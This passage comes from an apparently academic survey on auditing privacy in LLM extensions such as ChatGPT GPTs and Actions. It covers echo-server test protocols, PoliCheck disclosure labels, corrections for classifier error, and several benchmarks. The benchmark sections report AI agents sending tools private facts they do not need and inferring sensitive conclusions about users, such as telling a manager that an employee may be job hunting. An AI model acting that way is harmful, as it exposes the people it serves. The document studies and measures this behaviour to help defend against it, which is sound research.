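AudAgent can't monitor the job-search GPT because it is designed for agents whose control program runs on the user's own device, and ChatGPT's runs on OpenAI's servers. AudAgent's tests also used the policies of AI companies such as Anthropic, so an audit of an extension would need to use the extension developer's policy instead.

A more basic problem is that AudAgent measures retention only within the agent. It starts a timer when the agent first collects a piece of data and checks how much time has passed whenever the data reappears in the agent's activity. This can show that the agent still has Dana's email address after an hour, but not how long the job board keeps the address, which the developer's policy would describe.

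### Testing hosted software through conversation

Researchers faced a similar problem with smart speakers, because the code for many of their add-ons runs on servers that outsiders can't inspect. These add-ons are called skills, but they are unrelated to the instruction folders of the same name that AI agents use. *SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested 30,801 voice skills by holding automated conversations with them.

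Instead of the random taps used in a phone audit, this audit used replies that could move a conversation forward, which made it possible to observe how a skill behaved, including after a user tried to leave. It found 68 skills that kept listening to users' private conversations after a command to stop. Users would have had little chance of discovering this from the skills' descriptions.

An automated tester could explore LLM extensions as it would voice skills, by answering their questions and trying different requests. In a conventional voice skill, the developer writes the questions, so a request for a phone number comes from the developer. But in a GPT, the model may ask for the number because the schema has a field for it, because the builder's instructions mention it, or because it seems useful. The auditor needs a record of the tool call to learn whether the answer went to the developer.

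### A test protocol for the job-search GPT

An auditor could combine conversation with an echo server to find out what the job board would receive from someone like Dana. The following protocol is a proposal based on the methods above.

1. **Build the endpoint.** The auditor copies the schema with all its descriptions into a test app and points it at an MCP server that the auditor runs. The server logs the complete request, including headers. It always returns the same three invented jobs, because each reply enters the context window and could affect the next call.

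2. **Plant the values.** The auditor invents a person with details that are easy to recognise:

```
email:   dana.q7k2@audit.example
phone:   07700 900417
salary:  28,370
clinic:  Marlthorn Spinal Unit
```

3. **Write matched tests.** The two versions of each test differ in one respect, so that the auditor can tell what caused a change in the call.

| Subject | First version | Second version | Question |
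|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Dana asks for part-time bookkeeping work | She also mentions her operation and the clinic | Do health details reach the server? |
| Phone | Dana gives no phone number | She mentions it while complaining about nuisance calls | Does the model fill "phone" whenever it can? |
| Masking | The schema has no masking instruction | The schema tells the model to mask names | Does the instruction work? |

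The versions without a planted value also serve as a control. If the clinic's name appears in a call even though Dana didn't mention it, the name must have come from elsewhere. One possible source is the assistant's memory, since chatbots can add information from a user's past chats to the context window, as Jazlan and colleagues describe.

4. **Repeat in fresh sessions.** Each run uses a new chat in a test account with memory turned off, and the auditor runs the versions in random order. Repetition matters because the same prompt can produce different calls. Moran and colleagues avoided GPT-5 and later models for their policy analysis because those models don't let researchers fix the settings that limit random variation. The number of runs needed depends on how much the calls vary.

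5. **Log the conditions.** For each run, the auditor records the model's name and version, the date and time, the account type, the exact schema and any approval given to the call. If ChatGPT shows only a general model name, the date at least lets others compare the result with later tests.

6. **Search the calls, then read them.** A program can look for the planted values in plain, encoded and hashed form, as in a phone audit. It should also recognise 28,370 with or without the comma. The auditor then has to read the free-text fields, because the model might turn the operation at Marlthorn into "recovering from surgery", which contains no planted value but still reveals health information. The log should distinguish fields that were empty, copied exactly or reworded.

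7. **Try the real extension.** Finally, the auditor enters the same prompts into the real job-search GPT, or its replacement, and saves whatever the chat page shows of each call. A different planted email address for these runs would help the auditor trace any later mail back to the job board.

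## Comparing claims with flows, and what the GPT audits found

In the last step of a consistency audit, the auditor takes each data flow found in a schema or in logged calls, finds the policy claims that cover it, and labels the flow accordingly.

### PoliCheck's five labels

The five labels in Wu's GPT audit come from research on Android apps. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) defined them formally for PoliCheck, a tool that compares an app's traffic with its policy. PoliCheck gets the policy's claims from PolicyLint.

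Write a flow as *f* = (*e*, *d*), where recipient *e* receives data *d*. A claim has the form (*E*, collect, *D*) or (*E*, not collect, *D*). PoliCheck first selects the claims that are relevant to the flow:

*R* = {claims in the policy for which *e* ⊑ *E* and *d* ⊑ *D*}.

As before, *x* ⊑ *y* means that *x* is the same as *y* or falls under it. The label depends on which claims are in *R*.

| Label | Relevant claims |
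|---|---|
| Clear | At least one "collect" claim in exactly the flow's terms, and no "not collect" claims |
| Vague | Only "collect" claims, all with a broader term for the data, the recipient or both |
| Omitted | None |
| Incorrect | Only "not collect" claims, or a "not collect" claim that makes a specific exception to a broader "collect" claim |
| Ambiguous | "Collect" and "not collect" claims that contradict each other |

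As in Wu's audit, only clear and vague disclosures count as consistent.

Whether a disclosure is incorrect or ambiguous depends on which claim is broader. Suppose a company says it collects device information but not the phone's serial number. Most readers would take the second statement as an exception to the first, so if the app sends the serial number, the disclosure is incorrect. If the company instead denies collecting any device information but says elsewhere that it collects the serial number, readers can't tell which statement to believe, and the disclosure is ambiguous.

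Some contradictions appear only for particular recipients. For example, a policy might state that analytics providers receive the phone's advertising ID and that advertisers do not. These statements contradict each other when the app sends the ID to Flurry, which is both an advertising company and an analytics provider.

PoliCheck also scores how vague a disclosure is. If the policy's term is *a* steps above the flow's term in the hierarchy, and *b* steps below the most general term, the score is

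*v* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In a hierarchy that runs from "email address" through "contact details" and "personal information" to "information", a policy that mentions only personal information scores 2/3 for an email address. PoliCheck scores the data and the recipient separately, so an auditor can pick out policies that name the data precisely but describe the recipient only as a "third party".

### What the labels showed on phones and VR headsets

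Andow and colleagues applied PoliCheck to 13,796 Android apps, including popular ones selected in February 2019. They obtained the flows through dynamic analysis with random taps, then matched each destination to a company. For example, they counted traffic from com.walmart.android to walmart.com as going to the app's developer.

| Label | Flows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 223 | 0.5% |
| Vague | 25,578 | 56.1% |
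| Omitted | 14,409 | 31.6% |
| Incorrect | 1,930 | 4.2% |
| Ambiguous | 3,463 | 7.6% |

Of the 42,592 flows to third parties, only seven had a clear disclosure. The usual wording, that third parties may collect personally identifiable information, could describe almost any flow to almost any company.

Andow's team estimated that tools that compare only data types, and not recipients, would wrongly classify up to 37.1% of third-party flows as consistent with privacy policies. For example, Flash Emoji Keyboard, an app with more than 50 million downloads, sent users' phone numbers and device identifiers to the advertising company Avazu. Its policy disclosed that the developer collected device identifiers but didn't mention advertisers receiving them, so such a tool would have classified the sharing of those identifiers as consistent.

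In a manual check, PoliCheck's label was right for 139 of 153 flows. It did worst on omissions, where 7 of 25 were wrong, mainly because the policies spread the relevant information over several sentences. Omissions are the hardest label to get right because the program must find every relevant sentence and interpret it correctly. They also account for most of the inconsistencies in the GPT audits.

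PurPliance, a later mobile tool by Bui and colleagues, applied a stricter test that also compared the purposes of collection. It found inconsistencies in 69.66% of about 23,100 Android apps. The PoliCheck study found at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure in 42.4% of apps. Since the definitions differ, the two figures don't show that apps got worse.

In *OVRSEEN*, Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2021) adapted PoliCheck to virtual reality. They used each of 140 apps on a Quest 2 headset for seven minutes in March and April 2021 and recorded 1,135 flows. The existing hierarchy of data types had no terms for data such as the user's movements or play area, so they went through more than 500 new words and phrases and added 39 terms.

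They labelled 68% of the flows inconsistent, nearly all because the policies omitted them. Policies covered familiar personal data such as user IDs much better (57% consistent) than data from the headset's sensors (18%). Developers may have reused policies written for older products, though the study didn't test this.

The result also depended heavily on which policies the researchers included. Most VR apps run on an outside game engine, often Unity, which collects data of its own. When Trimananda and colleagues added the policies of Unity and the headset's maker to those of the apps, the share of data flows consistent with the policies rose from 32% to 74%. A user could in principle have learned about most of the data collection, but only by working out which other companies were involved and reading their policies too.

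### Labelling the job-search GPT

The recipient is easier to identify in the GPT audits, at least at first. The schema specifies the server, so the auditor can treat the Action's developer as the recipient, the "we" of the policy. The auditor then only has to match the data types.

Suppose the job-search developer replaces the one-sentence policy with this:

```
1  We collect your email address and other contact details.
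2  We collect your job preferences.
3  We never collect phone numbers.
4  We do not collect the messages you write.
5  We store your messages to improve our service.
```

PoliCheck's rules give the four parameters these labels:

| Parameter | Relevant sentences | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | 1 | Clear | Sentence 1 names it |
| salary | 2 | Vague | A minimum salary is one kind of job preference |
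| phone | 1 and 3 | Incorrect | Sentence 3 makes an exception, which the schema contradicts |
| original_text | 4 and 5 | Ambiguous | The sentences contradict each other |

If the developer deleted sentence 3 and the words "and other contact details", the phone number would be classified as an omitted disclosure. Both versions are inconsistent, but the original makes a false promise, while the edited one only leaves something out. An audit that reports a single rate of inconsistency doesn't show this difference.

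### How the most favourable label can hide a contradiction

Wu and colleagues use the same five labels but assign them differently. Their LLM labels each data type, such as a phone number, once for every sentence about collection, so a policy with thirty such sentences produces thirty labels for the phone number. The program then keeps only the label that comes first in this order: clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect, omitted.

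Part of this ordering is unavoidable. Most sentences in any policy have nothing to do with phone numbers, so "omitted" has to come last, or almost every disclosure would count as omitted. But ranking "clear" and "vague" above "incorrect" is a problem.

For the job-search GPT's phone number, the LLM might label sentence 1 vague, since a phone number is a contact detail, and sentence 3 incorrect. Under the rule, the final label is then "vague", and the disclosure passes as consistent even though the developer has promised never to collect phone numbers. Similarly, if the LLM labels sentence 4 incorrect and sentence 5 clear for "original_text", the final label is "clear". Under PoliCheck's rules, two disclosures in this policy are inconsistent, but with Wu's ordering, both could pass as consistent.

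The LLM can avoid this outcome if it detects the conflict, because it is instructed to use "ambiguous" when statements contradict each other. But the contradiction appears in the final result only if no relevant sentence is labeled clear or vague.

Very few "ambiguous" labels survived. In an earlier version of the study, with 2,596 Actions, they made up at most 0.7% of the labels for any type of data. PoliCheck labelled 7.6% of Android flows ambiguous, and Andow and colleagues, using PolicyLint, had found contradictions in 14.2% of app policies. Short, generic policies may have less room for contradictions, but the rule would produce a low figure even if contradictions were common. Wu's audit is therefore weak evidence about how often developers contradict themselves, but better evidence about omissions, because the ordering doesn't affect a data type that no sentence mentions.

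### What Wu and colleagues found in May 2024

Wu and colleagues found that the policies did not disclose most types of data that Actions requested in the May 2024 crawl. Nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of the data they requested, and 5.8% disclosed all of it.

That last group, 5.8% of Actions, has consistent disclosures, but some of them are vague. The abstract says that these Actions "clearly" disclose their data collection, but the paper's table of fully consistent Actions counts clear and vague disclosures together. In that table, an Action called Show Me has vague disclosures for all ten of its data types, and another Action has twenty vague disclosures and no clear ones. The share of Actions with only clear disclosures must therefore be smaller than 5.8%.

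The earlier version of the study shows which types of data developers tended to leave out. These are some of its results, as percentages of the Actions' requests for each type:

| Data type | Clear | Vague | Incorrect | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 48.3 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 38.1 |
| Name | 37.4 | 13.7 | 7.0 | 41.9 |
| Phone number | 27.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 54.5 |
| Precise location | 18.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
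| Search history | 10.1 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 73.4 |
| Password | 12.5 | 0 | 4.2 | 83.3 |
| Health information | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96 |

Some rows cover very few cases. The password figures, for instance, are consistent with a total of 24. Still, the pattern resembles the one in VR. Developers most often disclosed collecting email addresses and names, which standard policies have always mentioned. They disclosed collecting search queries much less often, though these are central to how an Action works.

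The worst case in the study is probably Moon Wallet, an Action for trading cryptocurrency. It requested 108 data items, including payment and financial information, and its policy listed none of them. The developer had used a template for the policy and hadn't filled in the placeholder for the product's name.

Other omissions are less serious. In the same breakdown, policies omitted 91.7% of settings and 87.7% of times and dates. Few users would expect a weather service's privacy policy to mention that it collects the date they ask about, but a single undisclosed date excludes an Action from the 5.8%. That figure would be more useful if it covered only data about a person.

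### What Carrillo and colleagues found in April 2024

Carrillo and colleagues restricted their comparison to personal data. They gave each GPT one label, whereas Wu's team labelled each data type separately.

- *Complete* means that the policy explicitly mentions every type of personal data in the GPT's parameters.
- *Partial* means that it mentions only some of them or uses general terms.
- *Broken* means that the policy mentions none of them, or that there is no working policy.

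Of the 5,286 GPTs in their data, 792 (15.0%) were complete, 2,258 (42.7%) partial and 2,004 (37.9%) broken. The remaining 232 had policies in other languages.

Most of the 15% had nothing to disclose. Of the 792 complete GPTs, 753 requested no personal data, so they passed automatically. The other 39 requested personal data and explicitly disclosed all of it.

The paper doesn't give a percentage for this group, but about 3,900 GPTs requested at least one type of personal data, so the 39 are about 1% of them. The breakdown by data type supports this low number, with only 42 entries for personal data in the complete class.

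The broken class needs a similar correction. If all 3,050 complete and partial GPTs were among the 3,400 with a usable policy, about 350 GPTs were classed as broken because of omissions in their policies, and the other 1,650 or so because they had no usable policy to compare. For most of this class, then, the problem was a missing or unusable policy link, which a platform could detect without analysing data flows.

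The results for particular types of data are worse than the overall figures suggest:

| Data requested | Complete | Partial | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 10 | 1,677 | 750 |
| Passwords and similar secrets | 2 | 183 | 288 |
| Email addresses | 13 | 154 | 231 |
| Phone numbers | 1 | 20 | 41 |
| CVs | 0 | 16 | 28 |

None of the 44 GPTs that requested CVs had a complete disclosure, although such GPTs were among the most heavily used. GPTs that requested employment data were in the broken class about 30 percentage points more often than others, and for financial data the difference was about 41 points. These large differences come from small groups of GPTs. Because few GPTs requested financial data, it explains very little of the variation in disclosure across the whole collection.

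Carrillo and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including ignorance of the rules, deliberate concealment and a lack of suitable tools. Their data can't distinguish them, because a developer who copied a generic policy would get the same label as one who wanted to hide something.

### GPTs that request whole conversations

A conversation text field like "original_text" can contain every other type of data. The paper's discussion reports that 1,831 GPTs captured the entire conversation and that only 0.5% of them acknowledged this in their policies. But the conversation text row in the breakdown adds up to 2,437 GPTs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the percentage, since the ten GPTs classed as complete are 0.5% of the first total and 0.4% of the second.

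The wording of the claim matters more, because a complete label requires a GPT to disclose *all* the personal data it collects. If the job-search policy stated that the developer receives every message but left out the phone number, the GPT would be labeled partial. Some of the 1,677 partial GPTs may therefore have disclosed that they collect conversation text. The share that acknowledged collecting messages is probably higher than the 0.5% with complete disclosures.

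"Entire conversation" is also a broad label for what these GPTs requested, because the category includes ambiguous fields that might receive only a single prompt, as happened in the team's echo-server test.

The result is important despite these reservations. Between a third and a half of the GPTs had a field that could carry whatever the user wrote, and almost none of those had a policy that fully described the data.

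### Why 5.8% and 15% are not comparable

Carrillo and colleagues describe their 15% as slightly higher than Wu's 5.8%. They attribute the difference to Wu's team counting data that no privacy law requires developers to disclose. That is one reason, but the two percentages also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Wu and colleagues, 5.8% | Carrillo and colleagues, 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl date | May 2024 | April 2024, plus an existing dataset |
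| Unit | Action | GPT |
| Data that must be disclosed | Everything the Action requests | Personal data only |
| Vague disclosure | Passes | Counts as partial |
| No policy | Apparently left out of the total | Counts as broken |
| No personal data requested | Other data must still be disclosed | Passes if there is a usable policy |

The unit of counting matters because many GPTs share an Action. A popular Action with a poor policy counts once in Wu's figure and dozens or hundreds of times in Carrillo's. The 3,400 GPTs with usable policies had only 2,140 different policies between them.

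Carrillo's team describes the 5.8% as 250 GPTs, but the unit in Wu's study was the Action. The 250 is 5.8% of about 4,315, the number of Actions whose policy files Wu's team could download, so the calculation seems to leave out Actions with no retrievable file. If those counted as failures, as in Carrillo's study, the figure would fall to about 5.4%.

Excluding GPTs that requested no personal data has a much larger effect, lowering Carrillo's rate from 15% to about 1%, which is below Wu's 5.8%. But Wu's team accepted vague disclosures and Carrillo's did not, so the difference doesn't show that Wu's results were more favourable to developers, and neither percentage can be used to check the other. Both studies do support the weaker conclusion that in spring 2024 few developers who requested personal data listed all of it in a policy.

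### Correcting for classifier errors

Both studies rely on automatic labels, and labeling errors can change the percentages considerably. Wu and colleagues report 86.57% precision and 98.77% recall for inconsistent disclosures, and an overall accuracy of 87.44%. These figures look good, but they give little direct information about how the method treats developers who did disclose their data collection, which has to be worked out.

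Together, the three figures imply roughly the following results for the 625 data items in the test:

| Reviewers' judgement | Labelled inconsistent | Labelled consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 468 | 6 |
| Consistent | 73 | 78 |

When developers had properly disclosed a type of data, the method wrongly labelled the disclosure inconsistent in 73 of 151 cases, or about 48%. The overall accuracy obscures this error rate because about three-quarters of the test items were inconsistent, and the method is very good at recognising those.

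The reconstructed 48% could be off by several points, because the published figures are averages that may not all come from the same table of results.

If the error rates are known, there is a standard way to correct a measured rate. Let *m* be the measured share of inconsistent disclosures, *p* the true share, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, which is the share of consistent disclosures that the method labels correctly. The measured share consists of inconsistent disclosures that the method caught and consistent ones that it wrongly flagged:

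*m* = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Here *r* is 0.99 and *s* is about 0.52. If the method labelled 80% of a set of disclosures inconsistent, the corrected share would be (0.80 − 0.48) / 0.51, or about 63%.

The correction fails if the error rates don't fit the data. In the earlier breakdown, 43.2% of the disclosures for email addresses were omitted or incorrect. Putting 0.432 into the formula gives about −10%, which is impossible. That breakdown came from an earlier run, which may have had different error rates. More likely, the problem is that error rates vary by data type. "Email address" is an easy phrase to find in a policy, so the method probably wrongly flags disclosures for email addresses far less often than those for free-text queries, where many of its known errors occurred. Correcting the rate for one type of data requires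 error rates for that type, and Wu's team published only overall ones.

Errors accumulate when the unit is a whole Action. To be among the 5.8%, an Action had to have every one of its data types labelled consistent. Take an Action with five types, all properly disclosed. If the errors were independent, the chance of five correct labels would be

0.52⁵ ≈ 0.04,

so the method would recognise only about one such Action in 25. With a single data type, it would recognise about half. The errors are probably not independent, since one misread sentence can affect several types at once, and that would improve the odds. The true share of Actions with consistent disclosures could nevertheless be several times 5.8%. Borrowed policies work in the opposite direction, because the method can credit a small developer with Google's disclosures. There isn't enough published information to say what the corrected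 figure would be.

Carrillo and colleagues' complete class has the same weakness because it relies on PoliGraph, a grammar-based tool with a recall of 66%. If a policy disclosed three types of data in three separate statements, the tool would find all three only about 29% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Some GPTs classed as partial were probably complete, so the figure of 39 for the complete class is likely too low.

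Newer language models could reduce these errors. Khatun and Bello reported high scores in July 2026, but their task was easier, with broad categories and no schemas to match, and only one person had labelled their test policies. A repeat of the GPT audits would benefit most from a larger hand-checked sample of *properly disclosed* data, because Wu's method made most of its mistakes there.

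## The model decides what is sent

Even an audit that labelled every disclosure correctly would assume, as mobile research does, that the software has a fixed set of data flows. This is mostly true of phone apps. If two people have the same version of an app in the same state and press the same buttons, the app sends the same fields. A researcher who records an app sending the phone's location after a tap on "search" can assume that the same tap sends the location on other phones. Developers can vary an app's behaviour, for example by testing a feature on some users, but a programmer has still written each variant in advance.

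The job-search schema is just as fixed, but the model fills in the fields, so two users with the same request may send the job board different data.

### Data flows as probabilities

For an LLM extension, the auditor has to ask how likely a call is to contain a given type of data, *d*:

*p*(*d*) = P(the call contains *d* | *s*, *x*, *h*, *m*, *T*, *v*).

The conditions are:

- *s*, the schema with its descriptions
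- *x*, the user's prompt
- *h*, the earlier conversation
- *m*, any stored memory of past chats
- *T*, the other tools loaded, whose results enter the same context window
- *v*, the model version

The model can't send Dana's phone number if it isn't in the context window. If she mentions the number while complaining about nuisance calls, one model might have a 30% chance of sending it and another a 5% chance.

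The rate across all users is an average over their chats:

*r*(*d*) = Σ P(*c*) *p*(*d* | *c*),

where *c* is one combination of conditions and P(*c*) is how common it is. Reading the schema reveals only *s*. An echo-server test estimates *p* for a few combinations. Outsiders don't know P(*c*), because they can't see what other users write.

Memory can greatly increase how much an assistant leaks. In *HEAMS* (2026), a test with 729 tasks, assistants without memory leaked 1.2% of the fields they should have withheld. Assistants that had the stored information in context, or got it from one of three memory systems, leaked between 46% and 53%. Part of this increase occurs simply because assistants without memory lacked most of the data, and could supply only 26% of the fields they were supposed to share. But an auditor who turns memory off to keep test runs comparable will miss these leaks. Leaks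 also accumulate across tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, a small open model had leaked about 26% of users' attributes at least once.

An update to ChatGPT's model could also change what the job board receives, even if the schema stays the same. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to disclose stored details in the wrong setting, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

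### Two tests of unnecessary sharing

Li and Xu wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal information and marked which details each tool needed. They gave the requests to three models, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with instructions to minimise personal data, for 120 runs in total. In a request about the weather around a cardiology appointment, the weather service needed only the city, but a model also sent a street address and the note "cardiology appointment at 2pm". When a user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks.

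In the runs with the ordinary prompt, 81–88% of calls included at least one unnecessary item, as noted earlier. The models sent 35–41% of all the unnecessary items they could have sent in those runs.

The sample is small. GPT-4o's figure of 81.5% would fit 22 of 27 calls, for example, and sampling error alone would then allow a true rate from about 63% to 92%. Li and Xu also ran each request at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words. This makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the calls would vary in ordinary use. Some of their labels are debatable. They counted a calendar entry that named a couples counsellor as over-sharing and preferred "Appointment", which reveals less to the calendar company but is less useful to the person reading the calendar.

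*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate websites, using 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a service for software teams. Each instruction came with a chat, email thread or note that mixed the information needed for the task with private facts. In one task, an agent asked to comment on a code change also revealed a colleague's upcoming absence, which it had read about in the chat. GPT-4o judged whether each action revealed any of the private facts.

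Three models appear in both studies, although the Claude versions may differ slightly:

| Model | Li and Xu: calls with unnecessary data | The same, with privacy instructions | AgentDAM: tasks with a leak | The same, with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 11.8% | 6.1% |

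Claude had the worst result in one test and the best in the other, and the tests used different tasks and units, so neither percentage describes the model in general. The web agents completed fewer than half of their tasks, and an agent that gets stuck before writing anything has little chance to leak data.

Leaks depended heavily on the kind of task. At least one model leaked private facts in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Privacy instructions cut the number of forum tasks with leaks to 18, while the number for GitLab comments went from 10 to 11 out of 20. Longer text gives a model more room to include unnecessary details, and a field like "original_text" has the same problem.

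Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each private fact would be acceptable, and concluded that such questions make models look more careful than they are. Their comparison seems to contain an error, because the privacy scores it lists for the agents are identical to the agents' task-completion scores. With the privacy scores from elsewhere in the paper, the conclusion holds clearly for GPT-4o (92% when asked, 64% as an agent) and GPT-4o mini. The difference nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and both Llama models scored better as agents than when asked.

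### Results for models of 2026

Newer models still send unnecessary data. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents multi-step business tasks and connected them to simulated services that logged every value the agents sent. Annotators had decided which tools needed each private fact. For instance, a clinic's registration tool needs the patient's symptom, but its payment tool doesn't.

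In the 1,150 tasks written for the test, the agents sent a tool a fact it didn't need in between 16.5% and 28.6% of the cases where they could have. GPT-5.5 did so in 18.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 18.5%. In one task, GPT-5.5 sent the right facts to the identity and clinical tools, then copied the patient's name, phone number, symptom and insurance type into a handoff note for administrators. Across the agents, more than 80% of the "message", "description" and "work_notes" fields that contained text included at least one fact the recipient didn't need. But the agents had not seen the annotators' rules, and a hospital might well want the patient's name in a handoff note.

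*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested models from the autumn of 2026 on 265 workplace tasks. It measured the facts that agents gathered for a decision and the messages between agents, not calls to outside developers. When a single agent had all the information and a strong privacy instruction, GPT-6 Astra included 19.3% of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 included 40.3%. Because a leak in any of the three runs counts, GPT-6 Astra's average for one run could be anywhere from 6.4%, if it never leaked the same fact twice, to 19.3%, if it leaked the same facts every time.

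The type of fact made more difference than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol included 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. Dana's back operation is the second kind, because it explains why she wants part-time work. A recent model might leave out a remark about her sister's divorce and still mention her operation.

A model can also infer something about the user and send it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing an expense report for the user's manager. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact who recruits for a competitor and a web search about non-compete agreements. None of these reveals much alone, but the agent combines them and tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

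TOP-Bench tests whether models reveal sensitive conclusions that depend on combining results from several tools. In each of its 1,000 synthetic tasks, the model chose from six tools, received prepared results and wrote an answer. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Privacy instructions lowered the rate by at most three percentage points when the models' reasoning mode was off. When it was on, the largest drop was from 81.4% to 69.8%.

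Qiao and colleagues built every task around such a conclusion, so the 88.6% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also examined final answers, not tool calls. But a model could write the same conclusion into a free-text field in a tool call, and an auditor searching the call for planted values would find no match.

### What clean test runs can prove

Suppose an auditor runs the nuisance-call test 60 times and the phone number never appears in a call. If the true probability is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

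(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well for more than about 20 runs.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the phone number isn't sent in any of 60 runs, it could therefore still be sent in about 5% of chats. At that rate, if 10,000 users had the same chat, the job board would receive about 500 phone numbers. A single run in which the number is sent proves that the flow can occur, as it would for a phone app, but is little evidence of how often it does.

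Each bound also covers only one type of data. An auditor who tests 20 types and wants all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence has to use about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

The bound applies only to the conditions the auditor tested. Sixty runs of one prompt give no information about a differently worded prompt, and the result no longer applies once OpenAI replaces the model. The runs must also be independent. At temperature 0, sixty nearly identical calls provide little more evidence than one.

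Using 60 different prompts doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one chat in 200 mentions a phone number in passing, and the model sends the number in 40% of those chats. The model then sends a phone number in 0.2% of all chats, and an auditor who could draw 60 real chats at random would have an 89% chance of never seeing one sent. An auditor who wrote 60 prompts that all mentioned a phone number would almost certainly see the model send one. Targeted prompts are therefore better for finding flows, but estimating how common those flows are requires a sample of real chats.

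### Responsibility for data the schema didn't request

Suppose a job-search schema asks for a city and the policy discloses "your city", but the model sends "14 Mill Lane, Leeds". The developer then receives a home address it did not request. An audit that compared only the call with the policy would report an omitted disclosure.

Holding the developer responsible is reasonable because the developer wrote the field's description, runs the server and can delete the address when it arrives. If the server logs every request, the developer is storing home addresses and the policy is wrong, regardless of the schema. Carrillo and colleagues hold the creators of GPTs responsible for safeguards. Excusing developers whenever the model wrote the value would also give them a reason to write vague descriptions.

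The case against the platform starts with its control over the call. OpenAI chooses the model, runs it and sends the result. It can compare the conversation with the call before anything leaves its servers, whereas the developer sees only what arrives. The developer can't test every way a user might phrase a request, and a model update could make an accurate policy inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues designed their monitoring tool on similar assumptions, that outside tools receive only what the agent sends them and that the agent may disclose more than its policy allows.

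It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The platform should be responsible for sending a value that the field's description excludes, and the developer for whatever the description covers and whatever the server keeps. On this view, the first home address sent in a "city" field is the platform's mistake. If the server stores it, the developer has also collected it, and has less excuse with every address that appears in the logs. With "original_text", the developer is responsible from the first call, because the schema specifies the user's whole message.

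Legal responsibility may be less clear-cut. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, so a regulator would have to work out which decisions OpenAI and the developer each made. An auditor can help by reporting unrequested data separately from requested data that the policy omits, and by including the exact field description and the number of runs in which the data appeared.

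### Narrower fields, previews and filters

The cheapest remedy is a schema that leaves the model less choice. A developer who serves only a few places could list them:

```
- name: city
  description: City only, no street or postcode
  enum: [Leeds, Bradford, York]
```

"14 Mill Lane, Leeds" is not on the list of allowed values, so the platform could reject it before sending the call. If only the developer's server checked the value, the server would already have received the address. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that platforms check schemas automatically and discourage overly broad fields. But a narrow "city" field achieves little if the schema also has a free-text field. Hu and colleagues found that models put facts back into notes and descriptions even when the structured fields had no place for them.

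The editable preview that Carrillo and colleagues recommend would let Dana easily spot a street address in a field marked "city". It would be less useful for a long message or for an agent that makes many calls in a row, since people tend to approve repeated requests without reading them. It also has no effect on calls the user has chosen to always allow.

A filter on outgoing calls needs no attention from the user. Li and Xu's filter, also called ToolMinimize, detects sensitive items in a call and removes or generalises those it classifies as unnecessary for the receiving tool. They measure the result with a privacy cost, which adds up the sensitivity of each unnecessary item and gives more weight to less trusted recipients. A weather request containing a cancer hospital's name, street address and postcode scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The score falls to 0 when the filter replaces these details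 with "New York, NY".

On 307 calls from three models, the filter reduced the cost by 81–92%, counting only the items it detected. The basic filter found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%. Li and Xu also report that every rewritten call kept its required fields, but only 16 of the 20 tasks they ran gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which the filter had removed a necessary address.

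Gupta and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two other filters. With either filter, an agent passed on about 6% of inappropriate facts, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter. The share of necessary facts passed on also fell, from 97% to between 75% and 78%.

OpenAI would have to run such a filter for the job-search GPT, because OpenAI's servers send the calls. The filter would need to remove the mention of Dana's back operation from her message but keep "part-time", which the job board needs to find suitable work.

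## Hosted code, changing tools and chains of recipients

A filter on outgoing calls can limit what reaches the job board, but not what its server does afterwards. An auditor can't read the server's code, and the developer can replace it at any time or start passing Dana's details to another company. Auditors of mobile apps have the same difficulty to a lesser degree, because they can keep a copy of at least part of what they study.

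### What an app package preserves

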